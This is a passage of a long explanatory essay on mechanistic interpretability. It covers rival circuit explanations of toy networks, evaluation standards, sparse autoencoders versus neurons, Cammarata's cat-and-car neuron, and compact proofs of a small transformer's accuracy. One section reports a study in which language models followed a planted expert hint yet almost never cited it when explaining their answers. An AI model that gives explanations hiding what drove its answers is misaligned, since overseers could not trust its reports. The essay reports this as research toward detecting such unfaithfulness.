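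Redwood Research expects to accept interpretability arguments that later arguments may overturn. It contrasts this with mathematics, where, once someone has proved a statement, no one will find a better proof of the opposite.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

The problems so far could all be due to imperfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether an explanation that passes its test without error must be the right one. They used networks so small that they could try nearly every possible explanation.

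The main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. This can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Researchers who want to explain the network have to say which operations it uses and which neurons carry them out.

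Researchers can begin by looking for a circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that fitted the activations, and found 45,543 in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Researchers can also begin with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that follow its steps. They test a match by copying a neuron's activation from one input into a run on another, making the corresponding change in the algorithm, and comparing the two outputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons without errors, including some for each algorithm.

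Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

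Theorems can also have several proofs. There are dozens of proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but they all support the same claim, and any one of them is enough to establish it. An explanation of a network is itself the claim. If the network first computes "A or B" according to one explanation, and "A without B" in the same neuron according to another, the two explanations disagree about the network. A test that passes both has probably passed something false, like a Lean kernel that accepted both a statement and its negation.

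How serious this is depends on the claim. Each of the 85 circuits has enough neurons to compute the function, and saying so of all of them involves no contradiction. The contradictions arise when someone claims that each circuit is how the network computes it. Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers could do without a unique explanation, as physicists do when they use two formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions. This seems reasonable as long as the explanations do predict the same things. A researcher can check every case for a network with two inputs, but not for a language model. Two explanations that agree on every sentence in the test may disagree about the next one, and people want to know the mechanism largely to predict such cases.

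Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in these experiments are toy models. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, so it may leave less room for rival explanations, though nobody has shown that it does.

### The case that explanations can be true or false

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that explanations of networks are nonetheless not a matter of taste. A network goes through definite intermediate steps, and researchers can record and alter each one exactly, which most scientists cannot do with what they study. An explanation also implies intermediate steps. The paper calls an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations. Explanations are also falsifiable, because they predict activations and the effects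 of changing them.

This standard is more demanding than the ones Méloux and colleagues tested. Their 85 circuits had to account only for the neurons they contained. An explanation that had to match every layer would have fewer alternatives, and Méloux and colleagues suggest a requirement of this kind.

It is less clear whether only one explanation would be left. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think so, and adapt an old argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the theories of physics predict so much, so accurately, that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations layer after layer is likewise probably close to the truth. This is a persuasive reason to trust a successful explanation that has no competitors. It helps much less when several incompatible explanations succeed equally well, the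 situation Méloux and colleagues produced.

"Closely match" also needs a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at some level of precision and with some way of measuring it, and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. A guarantee of safety requires a closer match than a rough means of steering the model. Once people have chosen, whether the explanation meets the standard is a question of fact.

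The scores for the GPT-2 circuit are all correct, but they measure different things. The 87% is the share of the average logit difference that remains when the other heads are held at their averages over three-name sentences, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The scores above 100% measure other quantities. The scores seem to conflict only if one reads them all as measuring how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, which nobody has defined. Mathlib contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis years before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, whereas Wang and colleagues had to devise the statement, the test and the explanation together.

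In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that tests can refute an explanation but can't prove it true. They suggest choosing among the explanations that survive testing as scientists often choose between theories, by qualities such as simplicity, success on new data, and how hard it is to adjust the explanation without making it worse. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation for the toy networks.

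### Attempts to agree on a standard

If the trouble is that everyone asks a slightly different question, an obvious remedy is to agree on one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, takes this approach with four tasks and five models. Half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, and the other half compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information.

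For circuits, the benchmark requires each method to supply a range of them, from small to large. It plots faithfulness against size and takes the area under the curve, so nobody can report only the size that scores best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark did well by combining several methods and by leaving out components whose effect on the model was unstable.

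One unwelcome result from the benchmark is that the features found by sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for locating information. Such comparisons are useful, and people with a stake in a method can't easily avoid them. But they only show which method does best on a shared test, and a method that finds high-scoring circuits may still find the wrong ones, for the reasons Méloux and colleagues give.

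*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the lack of a proper comparison. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. With the hint, three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet when the models explained their choices afterwards, three of the four tested gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases. These results leave open whether the part of the computation that produces the explanation uses the hint at all.

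In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations that identified the hinted answer very accurately. Altering it had a large effect, clearly larger than altering a comparable random pattern did. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled, so that the resulting pattern could contain no information about which answer the expert had favoured. Altering this pattern reproduced 61 to 76% of the original effect.

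The proposed standard requires a control for every positive result, made by the same procedure but with the relevant information scrambled, and only the excess over the control counts as evidence. The researcher also has to fix the methods before looking at the final test data. A result that fails is called "not established" rather than false, because the model may use the information in a way that the test didn't cover. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control alterations differed in size, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with that doubt. The standard is good at rejecting weak evidence, but it isn't meant to certify an explanation as correct.

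The broadest proposal is the evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026. They want researchers to report on five things:

- whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing it
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result survives a new random seed or a paraphrase of the input
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
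- whether the explanation helps people

Researchers should report all five results, including the unfavorable ones, and compare each circuit with random sets of components of the same size. An 87% score is stronger evidence for a circuit if random sets of 26 heads score 10% than if they score 70%.

Barez and colleagues don't claim that their measures are the only correct ones, and they warn that using all of them may be impractical for large studies. Their framework would make selective reporting harder, but it doesn't combine the five results into a single verdict. The GPT-2 circuit would therefore get a mixed report: 87% on one test, a bad failure on completeness, and no account of the neurons.

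The item about helping people takes the most effort to measure because it requires human volunteers. They predict what a model will do on new inputs, some with the explanation and some without, and the explanation's score is how much more accurate the first group is. Wang and colleagues did something like this informally when they guessed that a sentence about Mary's good day would make GPT-2 small name the wrong person as the one receiving the drink.

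## The cat-and-car neuron and the changing units of explanation

The explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses a name covers the model's attention heads but not its neurons. Many researchers had come to doubt that anyone could explain neurons one at a time, and their usual example was neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) of InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. In 2020 a group of researchers described it as responding to both cats and cars. In October 2026 one of them, Nick Cammarata, wrote that they had misread it. By then, much of the field had switched from neurons to another unit of analysis, partly because of this example, and Cammarata now wants to return to neurons.

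### A neuron with several meanings

To find out what a neuron in an image model does, researchers usually run many images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Some neurons, such as those that respond to curves, are easy to name. Others respond to several apparently unrelated things, and *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and five colleagues, calls these neurons polysemantic. One example is neuron 4e:55, which the paper describes as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a phrase quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 explainer for general readers.

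*Zoom In* also showed a circuit that Olah and Cammarata had found the year before. A car detector in one layer fed into a set of neurons in the next that mostly responded to dogs. The researchers thought the network was saving space by storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it, and they called this superposition.

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern over several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. The activations of 1,000 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a concept's pattern is a direction in that space. Two concepts don't interfere if their directions are at right angles, and they interfere only a little if the directions are nearly at right angles. At most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far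 more can be nearly at right angles.

The explainer's example fits five concepts into two neurons. Each concept is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows start from a single point, 72 degrees apart. A later layer measures the activations along each arrow. If only the first concept is present, the layer gets 1 for that concept, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so it can identify the first concept correctly by ignoring everything below 0.5. But if the first and third concepts are present together, each measures only 0.19, while the second, which is absent, measures 0.62. This arrangement suits concepts that rarely occur together. With thousands of dimensions, the interference between concepts is much smaller.

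If networks work like this, labelling neurons is close to hopeless. A network could pack the concepts in many different ways and work almost equally well, so researchers would learn nothing about either concept from finding that cats and cars share a neuron. They would have to separate the concepts before they could label them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool for unpacking them is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations x from the network and does two calculations:

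f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first turns x into a longer list f, with one number for each feature. ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. The second uses f to build x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and researchers call the whole collection a dictionary. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this quantity small:

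‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, which pushes most of the numbers in f to zero for any given input. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ, and the length of f. Neither term measures what a feature means or what the network does with x afterwards.

This can matter even with two neurons. Suppose both have an activation of 3. A dictionary with one feature per neuron reconstructs them exactly with both features at 3, for a penalty of 6λ. Adding a third feature for the direction halfway between the two allows an exact reconstruction with that feature alone at 4.24, which reduces the penalty to 4.24λ. If such inputs are common and the dictionary has room for another feature, training will favour the third feature, whether the network uses the combination as a concept or just uses the two neurons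 separately.

Sparse autoencoders became popular because people could label their features. When Anthropic graded the neurons of a small language model in 2023 on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Features scored much better, but they didn't reproduce the network very well. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

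### Different dictionaries from the same network

If features are the network's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only around 30% were shared.

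Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes in the same year. The larger ones contained some features that the smaller ones missed altogether. They also trained an autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that a dictionary is neither a complete list of a network's concepts nor a list of its smallest ones.

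A large model may have millions of features, so two dictionaries with room for only some of them could differ a great deal even if every entry in both were real. This defence of autoencoders doesn't explain why the Einstein feature can be decomposed, and it gives researchers no way to tell a real feature from one that training favoured because it let the autoencoder use fewer features at once.

Transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation, have a similar problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features nearly duplicate single neurons, pointing in the same directions and activating with them. The remaining features included many recognisable concepts that no single neuron represents, but they varied with the random seed and did not match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The stable features were largely ones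 that researchers could have found by examining the neurons directly.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A harsher test is to fit an autoencoder to an untrained transformer, whose weights are still random. Researchers who did this found that the features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, count this among several cases in which standard methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

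The autoencoder results are less absurd than the salmon result because a random network scrambles the information in its input without destroying it. If the word "blue" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, some pattern in the activations several layers later will correspond to "blue", and an autoencoder can find it. The label "active on the word blue" is then correct, but it doesn't establish that the network learned the concept or uses it. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learning, but an average score can't show which ones.

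Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against a specific alternative, such as a random network. The random network serves as a control, like the shuffled labels in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, where only the excess over the control counted as evidence.

### Cats and cars reconsidered

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he describes returning to InceptionV1 and asking what single thing 4e:55 might detect. His answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but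 not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to pool tables, so these observations favour the V-shape explanation.

He has since softened it slightly. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he explained in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is weaker than the claim that the neuron detects only V shapes. A pure V detector should respond equally to any V of the same size and sharpness, whereas a neuron that detects cats and cars by their shape could respond more strongly to a cat than to a flame. In both versions, the neuron does not group its subjects arbitrarily.

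Cammarata also withdraws the car circuit, because superposition would require some later neuron to recover the car from the pattern of dog neurons, and he says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

His other evidence comes from retraining. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has now trained a version with the same size and data but more recent design improvements, and he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions have one neuron for cars of every kind, while the large versions have separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition made up for a shortage of neurons, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

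He proposes what he calls recursive generalization instead of superposition. As training goes on, a neuron comes to detect new things that extend what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

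Theory doesn't settle the matter. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and spreads concepts over several neurons if there are too few. By that result, superposition would be most likely in the smallest versions of InceptionV1, but Cammarata reports broader concepts there instead. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that transformers fit extra concepts into the running total that the components add to, but not into the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while autoencoders remain useful for the running total.

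### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. GPT-4 wrote a short label for each neuron based on passages of text marked with that neuron's activations. Then, given only the label and some other passages, it predicted the activation at every word. The label's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) had a label that scored at least 0.7.

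A label can miss a neuron's weak second meaning and still pass, but it fails if the second meaning is equally strong. Suppose a neuron's activations on five words are 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0, and its label describes only the first word, so GPT-4 guesses 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.88, and the label passes. If the second activation is also 10, the correlation falls to 0.61 and the label fails. A label can also fail because GPT-4 described a simple neuron poorly or guessed badly from a good label, so a low score didn't show that the neuron had no single meaning.

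The newer figures instead measure how often neurons have one main meaning or job. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

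| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Number examined | 307,200 | 500 | Preliminary audit |
| To count, it needs | A label whose predictions correlate at 0.7 or more | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that counts | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The sample of 500 is large enough, since chance would move the result by only about four percentage points either way. The third row is the problem, because "one main meaning" is a judgment about how a neuron's strongest activations belong together, and a neuron can pass without anyone being able to predict its activations. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the figure more favourable still. A neuron with one meaning at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two successes, although it has two meanings. If 90% of poles pass,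 and the two poles of a neuron pass independently, both pass in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges much of this in a long footnote. He writes that the share changes with how far one goes into weak activations and with what one considers "one thing". One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Whether it responds to one thing or several depends on how weak an activation the observer counts. He included a single figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too much.

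### The objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The footnote partly concedes the point about definitions.

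He also worries that an explanation may miss some of what a neuron does, and that a harmless-looking neuron could have a harmful role in combination with others. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the unexplained 2 to 4% of its poles amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000. Labels for the rest wouldn't show how they work together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question.

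*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because labeling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what the network computes with it.

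In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a more recent model from Alibaba. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, a figure that covers only the neurons in the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, and not those in the parts that every word passes through. The model's average error in predicting text rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here as well, since a small rise in this error can cancel the gains from a good deal of training.

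They then ran three tests of neuron descriptions written by AI agents. A language model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, replacing its activations with ones guessed from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

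These are much better tests than counting meanings, because a wrong description can fail them. The first is fairly easy to pass. The label "the western United States" would probably pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado, since most random text is about neither. The second is more demanding, but it leaves out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small number of roles, which a short description can cover. The evidence supports this claim better than it supports the title of Cammarata's essay.

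They also now classify a neuron mainly by its role in the network's computation, and only secondarily by whether the texts that activate it have similar subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts didn't mention "John". When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their output, they found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

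Other research also supports returning to neurons as units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the neuron circuits from that study for subject-verb agreement were comparable in size and faithfulness to circuits built from autoencoder features. This removes one argument for training an autoencoder first, but it doesn't establish that neurons are the right unit, since the two kinds of circuit did about equally well.

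Another candidate for the unit of explanation is a curved shape in the space of activations. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* argues that some concepts take this form, which neither a single neuron nor a single straight direction captures. In a model that had learned to represent a car's position on a hill, moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another produced garbled output along the way and sometimes made the car jump to a different place.

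### Old theorems and old labels

Mathematicians change their units as well. Many once counted 1 as a prime number, and a table of primes that Derrick Norman Lehmer published in 1914 begins with it. There are five primes up to 10 by that definition and four by today's. The old count is still correct under the old definition, and anyone who knows both definitions can convert it by subtracting one. Both could be defined in Lean under different names, with a short proof that they differ only at 1. Later work could then use results about either.

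Such conversions require the old definition to be exact. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler stated that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Other mathematicians later found exceptions, such as a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Euler hadn't defined precisely which solids he meant, so they had to work out where the formula held. Labels for neurons and features tend to be inexact in the same way, unlike Lehmer's definition of a prime.

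The 2020 paper's finding that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars has held up. Anyone can run the same images through InceptionV1 and get the same activations, and even the revised essay reports this response. The paper's judgment that cats and cars are unrelated within the network has not lasted, because nobody had defined "unrelated". Other researchers built on this judgment when they turned to autoencoders.

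The label on an autoencoder feature, such as "active on mentions of Einstein", is a claim about one particular dictionary and may not carry over to the next. It still applies to the old dictionary as long as someone keeps the file, and its score on a fixed set of texts doesn't change. A label can sometimes be transferred. When a transcoder feature matches a neuron in direction and activation, as in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the neuron can take the same label, which then remains usable without the transcoder. But if a feature disappears when someone changes the random seed, the new dictionary has no matching feature to take its label. Some labels are unreliable even within one dictionary, since paraphrasing the input can switch a feature on or off.

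Neurons have an advantage as units of explanation because they come with the network. Two teams that study neuron 4e:55 are studying the same thing, so they can disagree about what it does. But the next model has different neurons, and researchers have to label them from scratch.

### Explanations that fit together like a crossword

Cammarata doesn't expect any single label to be certain. He compares interpretability to a crossword or a jigsaw, in which each solved part limits what the neighbouring parts can be. On this view a network's size helps, because every explanation has to fit many others, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Explaining the whole network might be easier than explaining only the parts that matter for safety. He describes the most hopeful version of this as highly speculative.

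The comparison has some merit. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, the neurons that feed it most strongly should include detectors of slanting edges, and the neurons it excites should respond to pointed things. If its main input turned out to be a wheel detector, that would count against the label. The weights between neurons are exact numbers that nobody can adjust to suit a theory. If a wrong label has an even chance of fitting each neighbour, it will fit ten of them only about once in 1,000 times.

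That calculation assumes the ten tests are independent, but tests of labels often aren't. The same language model may write all the labels and repeat the same mistake. If it can see the neighbours' labels, it may choose a description that fits them. A vague label such as "pointed" also fits too easily, because many things are pointed in some way.

A crossword can also have two solutions. On the day of the 1996 US presidential election, the *New York Times* printed one in which the winner's name was an answer. Both CLINTON and BOBDOLE fitted, because Jeremiah Farrell had written the crossing clues to work either way. For example, the answer to the clue about a black Halloween animal could be CAT or BAT. Solvers who chose the wrong candidate could still fill the grid without a contradiction.

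The tiny "exclusive or" network, with its 45,543 sets of labels, was in the same position. Cammarata wants labels for every neuron, not just those in one circuit, which is far more restrictive, so the result doesn't refute him. But it counts against assuming that size alone will leave only one solution.

To test how strongly agreement between the labels and the weights supports the labels, one could label a random network by the same procedure. Many labels near the input would be accurate there too, for the same reason the "blue" feature was. But labels deeper in the network should fit the weights between neurons much less well than in a trained network. If they fitted nearly as well, the agreement would come from the labeller rather than the network.

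Even a large difference would not amount to a checker, because a map of a million labels can contain thousands of mistakes and still be coherent. Agreement could be strong evidence if researchers wrote down which connections a new label rules out before looking at the weights. Tigges and colleagues came close to this when they used a neuron's description to write text that would activate it. But they tested one description at a time, and the crossword analogy depends on how the descriptions fit together.

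## A small transformer whose explanation was turned into a proof

A label like "cats and cars" is hard to check partly because nobody has defined exactly what it means. One of the interpretability results closest to the standard of mathematics starts from a task with an exact definition, finding the largest of a few numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a group led by Jason Gross, one of the developers of the proof assistant Coq, trained a very small transformer to do this, worked out how it finds the answer, and used that explanation to prove theorems about how often it is right.

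### How the model finds the largest number

The model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no neurons. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of those inputs. On average, the copies gave the right answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

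According to the explanation, the head first gives each of the four numbers a weight, which multiplies by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. Then it copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 12, 39, 40, 7, the head gives about 77% of the weight to 40, 23% to 39, and almost none to 12 and 7. So 40 gets the highest logit.

This leaves out a few small effects. A number's position slightly changes its weight, and the last number also affects the output without passing through the head. When the researchers set the positional effect on the weights to zero, average accuracy only rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but very few inputs contain only such small numbers.

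### Between a trivial proof and brute force

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the weights of any model of this design and calculates a number, and the argument, written once, proves that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model's weights therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas most verifiers for neural networks check small changes around one input. A complete proof would include a record of every step the program took, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

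The simplest program ignores the weights and returns 0. No model can be right less than 0% of the time, so the proof is valid and short, but the bound is useless. The brute-force program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. Its bound is exact, but it needs about 140 trillion operations. A program can also run the model on half of the inputs and prove a lower bound of about 50%. None of these programs requires understanding the model, so an explanation helps only if it leads to a better bound for the same amount of computation.

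The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It works because an attention head takes a weighted average. Consider the input 12, 25, 40, 7. The numbers 12 and 25 can cause a mistake by drawing weight away from 40 or by raising the logit of a wrong answer, but a mixture of the two can do no more harm than copies of whichever is worse. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, such as 12, 12, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore checks only the simpler inputs and assumes the least favourable order for each. Gross told the podcaster Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this takes only one insight, that the model gets the answer by attending to a single number.

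The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. Since weight rises steeply with size, numbers well below the largest get so little that it hardly matters which numbers they are. The program can therefore treat them all as the most harmful one. It counts the model as wrong whenever another number falls within a set gap of the largest, usually one to five steps. In the model the researchers studied most closely, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of inputs as wrong. Finding the right gaps took longer than brute force, but the search doesn't count towards the proof's length, because the program only has to check that the gaps work. Lean's kernel likewise checks a proof without repeating the search that found it.

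| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | What it uses from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Almost none | 0% | Nothing |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | Larger numbers get more weight |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | One number decides the answer |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | Nothing |

The bounds in the table are averages over the 151 models. By these figures, the whole cubic proof takes about as much computation as checking four inputs by brute force.

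Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants that take different shortcuts. They also applied these strategies to 604 more models, which find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers there are more than 10³⁶ possible inputs, and brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and establishes an average accuracy of at least 88.4% with certainty, which testing a sample of the inputs could not do.

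### Why a better explanation gives a shorter proof

A proof of accuracy has to cover every input. Someone who knows nothing about the weights can only try the inputs one by one. Each true general statement about the weights, such as "position hardly matters", lets the proof cover many inputs as one case.

Gross and colleagues tried to measure this by counting the values that a proof leaves unexplained, which the program has to look up or calculate because the explanation doesn't determine them. Brute force leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer.

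The explanation also has to be accurate. Several of the sub-cubic proofs replace the head's 64-by-64 table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which the score depends only on a number's size. This pattern dominates the table in every model, but more strongly in some than in others. Proofs of the same length tended to establish higher bounds for models where the pattern was more dominant, but the relationship was loose. Even in the group of proofs where the relationship was clearest, the pattern's dominance accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bound.

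When Gross and colleagues pooled all 102 strategies, however, more understanding was associated with worse bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use most of the explanation also discard most of the real model, and the bound has to allow for everything they discard.

### How small errors add up

The model calculates its attention scores by multiplying four tables of numbers. Once the researchers had removed the main patterns from each table, the rest looked like random noise. In the model they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise can't make the head give 39 a higher score than 40.

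To prove this, a program can multiply the four tables together and check the result. This is practical for one attention head, but in a network with nonlinear steps between the tables, such as layers of neurons, it would amount to running the model on every input. The alternative is to calculate a limit for each table separately and then combine the limits. One way uses the largest factor by which each table can stretch a vector (a list of numbers). The four factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Comparing two scores instead of measuring one raises this to 43.

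This calculation assumes that the direction each table stretches most is exactly the one the next table stretches most. The real tables don't line up like that, but nobody knows a short way to prove it, so a proof has to allow for the possibility. With an error of up to 43, the program can't rule out that the head gives 34 a higher score than 40. A cruder estimate, from the overall size of each table, gives an error of up to 2,732. That is several times the entire difference in score between 0 and 63, so the program couldn't show that the head gives even 63 a higher score than 0.

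Gross and colleagues found better estimates. One gives 5.67, which is still below the value of a single step. A faster version, whose running time grows only with the number of weights, gives 97, or about 14 steps. Switching to the faster version lowered the proved accuracy from 64% to 29%, although the model and the explanation were the same. One strategy, with a crude estimate for the direct effect of the last number on the output, proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

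This network has only one layer. In a deep network, each layer can magnify the errors of the layers before it, and the paper suggests there may often be no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up. Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist describes the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to consider every poison that can kill in tiny doses and show that nothing in the body acts like one.

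### The same method on other tasks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the method to a layer of neurons. They studied transformers that add two numbers and wrap round at 59. Earlier researchers had described the patterns that go into and come out of the neurons, but they had run all 3,481 inputs to learn what happened in between.

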